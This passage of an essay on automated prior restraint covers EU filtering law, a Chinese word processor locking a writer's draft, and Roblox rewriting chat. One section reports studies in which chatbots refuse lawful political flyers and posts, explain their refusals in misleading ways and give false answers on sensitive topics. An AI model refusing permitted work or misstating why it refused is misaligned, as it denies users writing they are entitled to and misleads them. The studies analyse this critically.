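- They can sue, though few people would do so over one post.

These rights go much further than any an American user has, and they resemble the safeguards Armijo wanted platforms to provide. They still fall short of *Freedman*, which requires the censor to go to court quickly and prove its case. Under Article 17, the user has to start the process, and the platform has to answer "without undue delay" rather than by a fixed deadline.

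Meta's figures show that appeals correct many moderation mistakes, and suggest that many others stand because nobody contests them. In the last three months of 2024, Facebook acted against 66.6 million items under its rules on adult nudity and sexual activity. Users appealed about 3.1 million of those decisions, fewer than one in twenty, and about 1.3 million appeals succeeded. Facebook restored only 92,700 items without an appeal. The success rate of about 42% doesn't mean that 42% of all the decisions were wrong, because the figures include posts that had already appeared and people probably appeal when they have a good case.

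The case for filters is strongest for exact or nearly exact copies of material that is unlawful in almost any setting. It is much weaker when the software must judge what someone meant, and an appeal in those cases does not adequately make up for a wrong decision.

### General monitoring, language models and private messages

The main limit on compulsory filtering is Article 8 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's general law on online platforms, which has applied in full since February 2024. Article 8 bars governments from imposing a general obligation to monitor what users store or send. During drafting, a committee of the European Parliament proposed banning most upload filters, but the final text omitted the ban.

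The ban on general monitoring still allows courts to order some filtering. In a 2019 case about a Facebook post defaming the Austrian politician Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, the CJEU held that a court may order a platform to block copies of a post the court has found unlawful, and posts with an equivalent meaning, whoever uploads them. If the building inspector won a defamation case, a court could order the company hosting the neighbourhood chat to block the bribery accusation from then on, provided the order specified what to look for. Under the CJEU's reasoning, this would count as specific monitoring because the company would be looking for one accusation, even though its software would have to check everybody's messages to find it.

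The ban also restrains only governments, so platforms may filter voluntarily. Under the Act, they do not lose their protection from liability solely because they search for illegal content diligently and in good faith. Other rules also encourage filtering. Under the EU's terrorist content law, a platform must remove material within an hour of an official order, and one that receives two such orders in a year may have to take further measures. These measures need not be automated, but Meta reports using matching so that known terrorist material "never reaches" its services.

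The Digital Services Act has no separate rules for moderation by large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, so its general duties apply. A platform must disclose its use of automation, give reasons for restrictions and provide appeals that software does not decide alone. EFF's 2026 post *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* calls automated moderation "the new norm". A language model can consider context that a fingerprint ignores, so it could spare many parodies and reviews. ECNL (2025), a European civil society law group, says language models could make decisions more consistent and let platforms label content instead of removing it. It also warns in *Algorithmic gatekeepers* that training data often underrepresents protest and dissent, and that most platforms rely on a few ready-made models. A gap in one model's training data could therefore affect users of many services.

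Language models also complicate the CJEU's reasoning. In the Austrian case, the judges assumed that a platform using automated tools would not be making an independent assessment. Vargas Penagos objects that the company still chooses what the tool looks for. His objection is even stronger for a model that classifies a video as satire or not based on its script, because the CJEU said Article 17 can't require that assessment.

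Private messages fall outside Article 17, which excludes electronic communications services. In May 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities order companies to scan for child sexual abuse material, including in private messages. In November 2025 the member states' governments agreed on a negotiating position that would drop compulsory scanning but let companies scan voluntarily.

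## The word processor that locked an unpublished novel

In China in 2022, a word processor locked a novel that its author was still writing, whereas the EU proposal concerned messages being sent to another person.

The author, who writes under the name Mitu, was using WPS, an office suite from the Chinese company Kingsoft that can store documents on the company's servers as well as on users' own computers. WPS had 321 million monthly mobile users at the end of 2021, according to Firstpost's *Million-word novel gets censored even before publication, Chinese censorship draws ire* (2022).

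Feng's *Chinese word processor WPS accused of censorship* reports that Mitu's unpublished draft ran to 1.3 million characters. She could not open it in WPS, either from the cloud or through the desktop program, and saw a warning that "the file may contain sensitive content and access has been disabled". Other reports have "forbidden" or "illegal" in place of "sensitive". Mitu complained to the company, which apologised and restored her access within two days. She says it told her that nothing was wrong with the file. Global Voices' *A Chinese office platform confirms that users' files on its cloud server* reports that, by her account, the company also admitted a flaw in its detection system and promised to fix it.

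Mitu described the lockout on Lkong, an online literature forum, in late June. The lockout became a national controversy in the week of 11 July, after an influencer reposted her post on the social network Weibo. Other users then described similar experiences, including a student who said a term paper had disappeared.

### What the company admitted and what is still disputed

Kingsoft issued two statements that week. *WPS Reportedly Modifies Users' Local Files Without Consent* (Li, 2022) reports that in the first, the company said it had suspended a shared document that broke the rules and barred other people from opening the link, and that users had misinterpreted this as the deletion of local files. In the second, Kingsoft cited the Cybersecurity Law and other rules, under which it "is obliged to review all content distributed through its platform", and said it never censors, locks or deletes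 files on users' own computers.

Kingsoft therefore admitted that it reviews documents and that it had suspended this one. The details of the appeal come from Mitu alone, and the date of the lockout is uncertain. Gizmodo's *Writer Gets Locked Out of Novel Draft by Chinese Word Processor* dates the lockout to 25 June, but Mitu told a Chinese news outlet that it happened in May.

She also denied having shared the document. According to the Taiwanese blog post *免費的最貴?* ("Is free the most expensive?"), she replied that customer service knew this perfectly well. But she had shared the draft with an editor in 2021, according to AI Data & Analytics Network's *China Just Censored an Entire Novel While it Was Being Written*, which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review. She may have meant that she had not shared it recently, and the old link might have been enough to bring the file under review.

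A reporter from the *Beijing News* tested the software by sharing documents that contained pornography or sensitive language. Anyone who followed the shared links reached a page denying access. The reporter explained that pressing "share" copies the document to the company's server, where an automatic check begins.

The test supports Kingsoft's account, but it shows only that sharing is one trigger. CPO Magazine's *State Censorship Accused of Reaching Into China's Cloud-Based Word Processors* says WPS may also scan files when users upload them, or at intervals afterwards, and notes that the company would not explain how the process works. To rule this out, a tester would have to upload the same documents, never share them, and see whether they remained accessible.

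It is hard to establish whether the lock affected a file on Mitu's own computer. The WPS desktop program would not open her draft, but Microsoft Word and another Chinese editor, Tencent Docs, still could. This suggests the block was in WPS and had not damaged the file. Mitu later said she had never accused the company of deleting her local copy. She said WPS had synchronised it with an older version from the server, after which she could no longer reach her latest text.

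Synchronisation keeps two copies identical, so a change on the server can overwrite the copy on a writer's computer. If that happened here, Kingsoft could truthfully say that it does not censor local files, even though a writer could still lose work from her own hard drive. The *Beijing News* reporter could not explain what had happened to the local file.

### What Chinese law requires

The National People's Congress' *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China (Amended in 2025)* (2025) forbids people to use the network to harm the nation's "honor and interests", incite subversion, or spread pornography or false information that disturbs economic or social order, among other things. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, companies that run online services must stop forbidden content, remove it, keep records and report it to the authorities. Rules issued in 2020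 also require platforms to set up "real-time inspections", according to ChinaFile's *I. Meatspace*.

The government mostly leaves companies to work out which words to look for. Batke and Edelson explain in *II. Service-Level Censorship* that the government can hold a company liable for illegal content even if the company did not know it was illegal. Each company therefore compiles its own list of keywords, and may block too much if it is unsure what is illegal. Some terms are sensitive only in combination. A worker who reviewed content for a large search engine said that "concentration camp" is not sensitive by itself but becomes so next to "Xinjiang", the region where China has detained many Uyghurs.

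Keyword lists are more likely to wrongly flag long documents than short ones. Suppose an innocent passage of 1,000 characters has a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching something on the list, independently of other passages. A short story of 5,000 characters would then have about a 0.5% chance of at least one false match, and a novel of 1.3 million characters about a 73% chance. The error rate is hypothetical, but longer documents face a higher risk with any tool that locks a whole document because of one passage.

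But Batke and Edelson also write that platforms want to keep popular posts online because they attract users. A private draft attracts nobody, so the company has less to lose by locking it. The company can still lose the customer, and some professional writers said they were thinking of moving to Microsoft Office.

The law may not have required Kingsoft to check an unshared draft. The company described its duty as reviewing content "distributed" through its platform, and saving a document to a server does not distribute it. But a company that risks a fine for missing prohibited content has a reason to interpret the duty broadly.

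That risk has grown since an amended version of the law took effect on 1 January 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *China's Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* notes that the amendment keeps companies' duties the same but specifies the penalties for breaking them. In serious cases, a company that fails to stop forbidden information now faces a fine of up to 2 million yuan (about $286,000), according to CTILS's *China's CSL Amendment*. The authorities can also shut down its app.

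After the controversy over the novel, Kingsoft also promised to remove advertisements from WPS by the end of 2023. In November 2023 it apologised for the wording of its privacy policy and promised not to train AI on users' documents, according to Yicai Global's *Privacy policy is controversial! WPS apologized late at night* (2023). Neither promise concerned checking documents for forbidden content.

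A cloud editor can lock people out even where no law like China's applies. On 31 October 2017 Google Docs blocked some users from their own documents for supposedly violating its terms of service. Google blamed a faulty update that had wrongly flagged the files, apologised and restored access. It corrected the error for everyone at once, whereas Mitu had to report hers, but in both cases the writers depended on a company for access to their own unfinished work.

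### Further than licensing went

A licenser's refusal kept a finished book from being printed but did not stop the author from working on it. WPS checked a draft that Mitu had not submitted to anyone for approval, and for up to two days she could not open it in the program she used to write it.

Drafts also contain words their authors may never publish, such as a villain's speech that goes too far or a scene the writer will cut next week. Milton complained that an author who thought of a late improvement had to go back to the licenser. Software can repeat the check every time a document reaches the server, even on versions the author has already rejected. The German constitutional court's worry that a censorship procedure paralyses intellectual life seems to apply even more strongly here, because a writer who knows about the checks may avoid a subject even in private notes.

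Mitu fared better in some respects than many authors under licensing. The company told her about the block, reversed it quickly and did not punish her. A two-day false positive is a small loss for a novelist, but it could be serious for a student with a deadline or a journalist with a story.

In The Conversation, the linguist Philip Seargeant argues that free speech protections assume people can turn their ideas into words and communicate them to others. The law can then wait until somebody has spoken before deciding whether to punish them. Because so much communication now passes through software, a government or a company can use AI to intervene before they speak, quickly and on a huge scale. Seargeant thinks laws that encourage automated filtering treat the legal procedures built up over centuries as technicalities, when free speech consists of those procedures.

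His own examples are upload filters and Britain's Online Safety Act, which regulates online platforms. These mostly concern the second half of his assumption, since a person who uploads a post has already put the idea into words. The WPS case comes closer to the first half. WPS interrupted Mitu while she was writing a book, though it did not stop her from forming sentences, since she had written more than a million characters before the lock. When people wrote on paper, the law hardly needed a rule against interrupting a writer in this way, because an official would have had to search the writer's house to do it.

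Seargeant's argument works better as a warning about what happens when nearly all convenient writing tools connect to a server and their makers all have the same legal duties. It is less convincing as a description of what people can no longer do, since Mitu could have opened another program or picked up a pen.

### Restraints that nobody can disobey

Freedman and Shuttlesworth both acted without the required permission and then won in court. Even a newspaper that defies an injunction gets its words to the public, although it usually can't contest the order afterwards. A writer whose file is locked has no comparable way to disobey, and so no prosecution in which to raise a defence.

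The writer may still be able to sue for access, as the plaintiffs did over Pennsylvania's web-blocking law. But the writer then has to start and pay for the case while the file stays locked, whereas the *Freedman* conditions put the burden of going to court on the censor.

In *Should We Make Crime Impossible?*, law professor Michael Rich (2013) studies measures of this kind outside publishing. He calls them "impossibility structures", which are government mandates intended to make a crime practically impossible for everyone, without any court finding that a particular person is likely to commit it. Ordinary criminal laws, Rich writes, prohibit conduct but don't prevent it. A compulsory device that brakes cars at red lights would be an impossibility structure, whereas a traffic camera only catches drivers who go through on red.

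He warns that this can protect bad laws from challenge. Virginia's ban on interracial marriage fell because Mildred and Richard Loving broke it and contested their convictions. The Supreme Court struck down Texas laws against flag burning and gay sex after people had broken them. If technology had made those acts impossible, there would have been no defendants to challenge the laws. Without trials, enforcement also disappears from public view, and people may not realise that the government is responsible for what they can no longer do.

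American courts usually tolerate a law that covers a little too much protected speech, because judges can make exceptions as individual cases come up. But if a machine prevents the speech, no such case arises. For this reason Rich calls impossibility structures that stop lawful speech "true prior restraints". His definition is close to Scordato's idea that a real prior restraint physically prevents speech.

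The WPS lock only partly fits Rich's definition. It applied to everyone who used the service, and Chinese law gave the company a strong reason to impose it, even if the law did not clearly require it. But it did not make writing the novel impossible, since other programs could open the file. Rich expects determined people to get around most such measures. Getting around a lock would be much harder if the document existed only on the company's server.

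Rich also sets out the case for prevention. If a machine stops people from committing a crime, they avoid arrest, prison and losing their jobs, and their families avoid the consequences too. A machine that applies one rule to everybody also leaves police and prosecutors less room to choose targets by race or politics. This argument is serious in China, where, as Batke and Edelson note, a person who posts illegal material may be jailed. Many writers would rather lose access to a file than be arrested for publishing it.

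The argument depends on the lock replacing prosecution, but in China it may not. Companies must record and report forbidden content, and Batke and Edelson cite research showing that platforms report influential users to the authorities. A writer could therefore lose the file and still face the police. Mitu says she had written nothing unlawful. If so, the lock did not spare her a prosecution.

Prevention is easier to defend in Rich's main example, a sensor that stops a drunk person from driving. The sensor measures alcohol against a fixed legal limit, and a drunk driver can kill someone within minutes. Deciding whether a scene in a novel incites subversion takes judgment, and a private draft poses no comparable immediate danger.

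## AI assistants that decline to write what the user asks

WPS locked words that Mitu had already written, whereas a person who asks an AI assistant for a text has usually written only the request. If the assistant refuses, it produces no text. Suppose the tenant asks ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for a flyer accusing the building inspector of taking bribes, and the assistant declines. The tenant still has the facts and the grievance, and can write the flyer without the assistant.

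When an AI assistant declines to write something, such as a flyer, the refusal is a borderline case of real-time intervention, because the software withholds only its own words. Refusal most resembles blocking, except that the user can override it by writing the flyer without help, which takes more work.

### How a refusal comes about

An AI assistant's tendency to decline requests comes largely from its training. Developers first train a language model to predict text from a very large collection, from which they may have removed some material. They then train it further on examples of good answers and on ratings of answers. If the ratings consistently favour declining a certain kind of request, the model becomes more likely to decline such requests. Because it learns a general tendency rather than a list of banned subjects, it can also decline requests that the developers didn't mean to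 cover. For example, training a model to decline to write threats against a politician might also make it decline to write satire about the same politician.

Company rules guide that training, and operators can add standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. The published rules are often loose. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025) reviewed the policies of eight AI companies and found that only the French company Mistral AI said precisely which groups its hate-speech rule protects. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, had no such rule. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, prohibited "offensive" content without defining it.

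Many services also run a separate classifier that can check the request before the model answers, or the reply as it forms. When the classifier's score passes a cut-off, the service may stop the reply or send the request to a different model, usually a weaker or more cautious one. Users can easily tell when a reply has been stopped, but they may not notice a change of model unless the company tells them. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) documents stopped replies from DeepSeek's service in early 2025. When asked in Chinese about 646 politically sensitive topics, the service sometimes returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk".

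A law may require a company to filter its training text, train the model to decline, install a classifier, or do all three.

### Which lawful requests chatbots refused

The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University that advocates for free expression, has tested how chatbots respond to contested but lawful requests. Its first round, in February 2024, covered six chatbots. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* quotes the finding that most of them refused more than 40% of the prompts. They were also generally willing to argue one side of a question but not the other.

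Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues ran the second round in August and September 2025, giving the same 64 prompts to eight models. Twenty-four prompts asked for the arguments behind a position, and forty asked for a Facebook post promoting one. The subjects included transgender athletes in women's sport, whether Covid-19 leaked from a laboratory, and whether Russia or Ukraine is responsible for the war. A reply that did the task counted as an acceptance even if it added counterarguments, and a reply that contradicted the request counted as a refusal. The table shows the share of prompts that each model accepted.

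| Model | Arguments | Facebook posts | All prompts | Same company, February 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 100% | 93% | 95% | – |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 (Mistral AI) | 100% | 93% | 95% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 100% | 85% | 91% | 46% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 100% | 68% | 80% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (DeepSeek) | 79% | 80% | 80% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 100% | 58% | 73% | 36% |
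| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 75% | 40% | 53% | – |

The six American and French models explained every position they were asked about, and refused only when the user wanted to promote one. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to write 17 of the 40 posts, while Anthropic's model in the 2024 round had written none. A company has some reason to treat posts differently from explanations, since one user can request thousands of posts and pass them off as the opinions of thousands of people. But people who want to take part in a debate need to argue for a position as well as describe the debate.

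Small differences in the table mean little. Each prompt is worth about 1.6 percentage points, the researchers submitted each one only once, and the gap between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 is four prompts. They also enlarged the set of prompts between the rounds, so some of the change since 2024 may reflect different questions, although it is hard to attribute Google's rise from 46% to 91% to that alone. Newer models have replaced most of those in the table, so the ranking is out of date. The more lasting finding is that companies can cut refusals substantially within eighteen months when they want to.

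A low overall refusal rate can hide uneven treatment. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, ran a larger test for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). In March 2026 it asked ten models from six companies, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. The models refused 34% of requests about the five places that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and 14% of requests about the other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

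The Board sent its requests in English from Australia, where Thailand's law against insulting the king does not apply. Gemini 3 Pro nevertheless cited that law when it declined to criticise him. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write four of five flyers against Turkey's president and attributed one refusal to a rule covering "any political figure, regardless of country". But it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. The Board cautions that a model's explanation of its own refusal is not reliable evidence of the cause. A user who believes the explanation may conclude that the company has a neutral policy.

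The Board had switched off the cloud providers' filters, so the refusals probably came from the models themselves. It could not tell whether anyone had intended them. Taiwan, which protects criticism of its government, had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten, so local law can't be the whole explanation. Training text may also contribute. PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* mentions a separate university study that found American models vulnerable to foreign controls when their training includes non-English text that governments have influenced. Government censorship could then affect a flyer in Australia even if no official contacted the company.

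### Refusals that a government requires

Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. A public service that could influence opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before it launches. By November 2025, 611 services had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*. This is a new form of licensing, in which the authorities approve the system that writes the texts and leave it to handle each one.

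*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a Chinese national standard by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect on 1 November 2025. It requires at least 90% of a model's sampled output to be free of 31 listed risks, and it bars companies from training on a source if more than 5% of it is illegal or "unhealthy". The model must refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously invite illegal content, but "all other questions shall be answered", so on paper a chatbot that refuses too much also falls short of the standard.

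Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu measured refusals by asking nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. In a 2026 article, Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, explain that they drew the questions from events that censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. They put each question to most of the models in 100 separate conversations. With the questions in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused at very different rates:

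- BaiChuan refused 60%.
- DeepSeek refused about 36%.
- Ernie Bot refused 32%.
- ChatGLM refused 10%.

None of the five American models refused more than 2.8%.

Some answers were worse than refusals, because a user who is refused at least knows to look elsewhere. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Models also produce false answers when they lack information about a subject, so not every false answer is censorship.

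Pan and Xu tested other explanations for the gap in refusals between Chinese and American models. If the only cause were that Chinese text omits what censors have deleted, asking in English should close most of the gap. The models did refuse less in English, but the difference was much smaller than the gap itself. If the Chinese models were just less capable, they should also have done badly on the thirty least sensitive questions, but the gap there was much narrower. ChatGLM, which refused least, came out before the 2023 rules took effect, although it also began as an academic project. Pan and Xu conclude that regulation may be an important factor but say their study does not prove it.

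In similar results from The Future of Free Speech, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 were the only models that refused to explain an argument. All of these refusals concerned subjects sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre or the treatment of Uyghurs. The researchers reached Qwen3 through a Google cloud service, which suggests that at least some refusals are built into the model itself. A foreign company that builds a product on Qwen3 could pass them on to its customers without knowing.

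### Hired writer or writing equipment

Professional writers often turn down work. A ghostwriter who declines to write the tenant's flyer has not censored the tenant, and American law protects that choice. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples. On this view, an assistant's refusal is even less serious than a ghostwriter's, because the tenant learns of it within seconds and can start writing the flyer. Unlike WPS when it locked a draft, the assistant has taken nothing from the tenant, and the neighbours can still read whatever the tenant writes.

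The comparison with a ghostwriter gets weaker as assistants become common. Few people have ever employed a ghostwriter, but many now start a letter by asking a chatbot for a draft. They would find a refusal as strange as a pen that stopped working at the name of a particular king. The option of writing the text themselves is also least useful to the people who rely on the help most, such as a person with a disability that makes typing painful or an immigrant who must complain to the city in a second language. Many users can't easily change tools either. The Oversight Board points out that one model may power a bank's customer service, an office assistant and a creative-writing app, and that the firms that build these products may find it hard to override a restriction in the model. Their customers may not know whose model it is.

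Whether refusals narrow public debate depends largely on whether the main providers refuse the same things. In 2025 they did not. A user whose request Claude refused could have gone to Grok, which accepted all 64 prompts, or to Llama or Mistral, which accepted nearly all. This is good evidence against the more alarming version of the argument. But refusals could become more alike if companies train on the same text, fear the same lawsuits or answer to the same regulator.

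How much speech the public loses also depends on what people do after a refusal, which neither test could measure because both used scripts instead of people. Suppose 1,000 people ask for a flyer or poem against governments that tolerate criticism, and another 1,000 ask for one against governments that punish it. At the Board's rates, the assistants refuse 140 of the first group and 340 of the second. If half of those refused give up, the public loses 70 texts against the tolerant governments and 170 against the others. If nearly all of them write the text anyway or try another assistant, the loss is trivial. A study of real users would do more to settle the dispute than another count of refusals.

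Until somebody does that study, the hired-writer view seems right about an open refusal by one company among several. It is much less convincing when the refusal is disguised, as the answer about Liu Xiaobo may have been. The Oversight Board wants companies to tell users when a law, a company policy or government pressure has affected an answer, and which country the restriction came from. Such a notice would take little effort to add, and the tenant would then know whether to blame the company or a government.

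### Whether AI output is speech

Unlike a ghostwriter who declines a job, software has no free speech rights, so American courts have to decide whether anyone else's rights protect what a chatbot writes. The best-known ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). A teenager had died by suicide after forming an attachment to a Character.AI chatbot that imitated a queen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother sued the company, which asked the court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds.

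In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway said she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage, as quoted in a chapter on American law by Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025). She left that question open but held that the company could rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's words. The case settled before the company needed to use that argument later in the case, according to *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026). No appeal court reviewed her reasoning, and a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts.

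Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues list the law professor Peter Salib among the scholars who oppose full protection. In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, Salib argues that when a chatbot produces a sentence, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating. He reasons that the software has no rights, and that the developer has rights but neither chose the sentence nor knew it was coming. This fairly describes a chatbot improvising a conversation with a lonely teenager. It fits the flyer less well, because the tenant decided what it should say, will read it before printing it, and will be responsible for it if it is false.

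Corbin Barthold, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, thinks Conway was plainly wrong and offers two grounds for protection. One is the reader's right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back foreign communist propaganda until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Court relied on the addressee's rights, and Barthold infers that a text's source doesn't matter. That inference is open to challenge because people wrote the propaganda. Barthold concedes that the Court has sometimes treated the right to hear as the counterpart of someone's right to speak, but he cites other decisions in which it valued access to information for its own sake.

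The second ground is editorial control, the freedom that *Moody* recognised in social media feeds. An AI company chooses the training text, the goals of training and the limits on what the model will write. When Google's image generator produced Black Nazis and Asian Vikings in early 2024, the public blamed Google, and Google changed the generator. Conway had doubted that a human choice lay behind each output, borrowing a question from Justice Barrett's *Moody* opinion. Barthold answers with the example of Jackson Pollock, who did not know where every drop of paint would land.

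Editorial control seems to justify refusals better than it justifies answers. A company doesn't pick the words of a particular reply, but it may well have decided that its model should not write protest flyers. Even a court that agreed with Salib about ordinary output might treat that policy as an editorial decision. The argument fails for refusals nobody planned, such as one Pan and Xu got from DeepSeek when they asked for travel advice about a section of the Great Wall.

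Barthold criticises two 2025 decisions for relying on Barrett's question, one by a federal appeals court in *NetChoice v. Bonta* and one by a North Carolina court in the state's case against TikTok. Both concerned social media, so neither decides whether a chatbot's output is speech. The dispute has also reached the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices and in July 2026 was considering a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. The Future of Free Speech's *Comments to the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) responded that the output of AI models is protected expression.

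### A law that makes every assistant refuse

Suppose a state barred AI assistants from helping anyone accuse a public official of corruption. Official corruption is a lawful subject, and a tenant who wanted to make that accusation in a flyer could still write it by hand.

If the output counts as the company's speech, the company can challenge the law and would almost certainly win. Because the law singles out a subject, the state would have to show that the law was the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. But the same protection would cover a company that chose to refuse such requests itself, and the tenant would have no claim against it.

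If the protection belongs to readers, the tenant could challenge the law too. Barthold relies on *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking an obscene book even if they didn't know what was in it. Under such a law, a bookseller would stock only books he had inspected, and the public would have less to read. An AI company that faced a fine for every forbidden answer would likewise refuse questions close to the forbidden subject, perhaps including how to report a bribe. This is collateral censorship again, and the readers' right would be an argument against it, though it would not oblige any company to answer.

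Salib's position gives the state its best chance, because a legislature could then present the law as a safety rule for a product. The tenant could still argue that the law restricts a tool people use to speak. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues cite Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson, who compare AI to the printing press and the camera as a tool that makes it "easier to speak". In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on paper and ink that fell on a handful of newspapers, even though paper and ink are not speech either. A law that switched off a writing tool for one political subject would look even more like an attack on the people who use it.

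The law would also take away the tenant's best remedy for a refusal, which is to ask a different assistant. Companies disagree about what to refuse, so a user turned down by one assistant may get help from another. A statute would require every assistant to refuse, before anyone had written anything a court could examine.

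## Roblox's rewriting of chat messages as they are sent

Rewriting software changes a person's words and sends the result under that person's name, unlike an AI assistant that refuses to write the tenant's flyer. In March 2026, Roblox, an online platform where people play games built by other users, introduced software that rewrites swearing in chat messages. The platform averages 132 million users a day, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Roblox says “chat will remain off”*, and many of them are children.

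Until then, Roblox's filter had masked forbidden text with hash marks. The company illustrates the drawback with a player who types "Watch out! There's a fkng monster on your ahhh!" to a friend, who sees only a row of hash marks and misses the warning.

### From "Hurry tf up!" to "Hurry up!"

According to Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility*, a message can go through four stages:

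1. Fixed rules catch known violations. Staff can use them to block new kinds of forbidden content within minutes of an event in the news.
2. Small specialised models look for particular problems, such as words on a forbidden list. They are fast, but they reason poorly and miss expressions that are still changing.
3. Very large models decide the cases that the small ones are unsure about. They can weigh more context but are too slow to check everything.
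4. If the violation is profanity, the software replaces it with permitted wording, drawn from phrases that players use in everyday chat. This can mean deleting the offending word or swapping it for a milder one, as GamesBeat's *Roblox rolls out real-time rephrasing feature for profanity* explains.

A rule or a small model would probably recognise the "tf" in "Hurry tf up!", so the message would skip the third stage. The other players would read "Hurry up!" Roblox still blocks personal information and more serious violations, such as threats.

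When Roblox's software rephrases a message, everyone in the chat gets a notice, and the sender also sees which words broke the rules. Roblox's announcement does not mention any way for the sender to approve the new wording, withdraw the message or send the original.

Roblox still counts the rewritten message as a violation, and a player who keeps swearing faces the same penalties as before, even though nobody else saw the original words. Rich's argument that prevention spares people from punishment therefore does not apply here.

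Roblox rewrites messages only in chat inside games, between players who have passed an age check and are either in similar age groups or trusted friends. Since January 2026, anyone who wants to chat has had to complete a facial age check. In its response to Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, Roblox says that players aged 9 to 12, for example, can then chat in games with users under 16, and players aged 16 or 17 with users aged 13 to 24. In-game chat is off by default for children under nine.

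The age estimates for under-18s are off by 1.4 years on average, so some children will end up in the wrong group. FlowingData's *Age verification on Roblox using AI is not good* (2026) quotes a report in Wired that the system had mistaken children for adults and adults for children. Wired also found people on eBay selling accounts verified as belonging to children for as little as $4.

Some players can still swear. Roblox lets trusted friends chat without filters outside games, and it may allow profanity among adults in certain restricted games.

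### What the company's figures measure

Roblox published several figures about its chat system, but none of them measures rewriting.

| Figure | What it measures | What produced it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% fall | Chat messages that the filter caught | Notices and time-outs, in experiments in 2025 |
| 6% fall | Consequences for players from abuse reports | The same notices and time-outs |
| Twentyfold fall | Missed cases of players sharing or asking for personal information | The improved filters |
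| 98% caught | English conversations that may involve personal information | A classifier, in an internal test published in 2025 |

The 2025 experiments combined notices with time-outs, so the results don't show which of the two changed players' behaviour. The notices also told players they had already broken a rule, unlike the prompts some services show before a person posts.

The twentyfold improvement is hard to interpret without a starting level. A drop in missed attempts from 20% to 1% would be twentyfold, and so would a drop from 2% to 0.1%. Roblox did not say whether the improved filters also stop more innocent messages.

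Roblox (2025) measured the 98% figure at a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of innocent test samples. Players send about 6.1 billion messages a day, so the same rate across all of them would mean about 61 million wrongly flagged messages daily, though the live filter may use a different cut-off.

In August 2026 the company released a new version of this classifier. Roblox reports that the old version had an F1 score of 63% on an updated internal test and the new one 91%. F1 combines the share of real cases a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The old version had scored 94% on the 2025 test. The drop doesn't prove that the filter had stopped working, because the two tests used different messages and in the later one the old model was given only one speaker's side of the conversation. But players' language changes quickly, and a score from one year may be a poor guide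 to the next.

Roblox could test rewriting fairly easily by turning it on for a random half of players, keeping hash marks for the rest, and comparing how often each group swore or reported abuse. It could also ask senders whether the rewritten message still meant what they had intended.

### What outsiders found before rewriting began

There seems to be no independent test of the rewriting yet, but *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (Kaushik and Hasan, 2026) examines the older filter. Kaushik and Hasan recorded 336 hours of video of the chat visible to players in four popular games during 2024 and 2025, capturing about 2 million messages from 105,214 players. The filter had masked at least part of 88,273 messages, or 4.3%.

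The researchers then used a language model to pick out conversations that looked unsafe. They checked 440 of its findings by hand and confirmed 322. Players had bullied and threatened each other, and some had asked children for their ages or addresses. In a trial, the language model missed more than a quarter of unsafe conversations, so the filter probably let through more of them than the study found.

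Kaushik and Hasan attribute many of the failures to judging each message by itself. An adult grooming a child (winning the child's trust to abuse them) may send dozens of messages that each look harmless. Masking one word also achieved little when the surrounding messages made the word obvious.

These results predate both rewriting and the compulsory age checks. They also cover only the harmful messages that the filter missed. The recordings show only what the filter left visible, so the researchers could not tell how many masked words were innocent.

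Rewriting could make this kind of research harder. The researchers found filtered messages by searching for rows of hash marks, but a rewritten message such as "Hurry up!" looks like something a player might have typed. A future team would have to match each notice to the right message or get the originals from Roblox.

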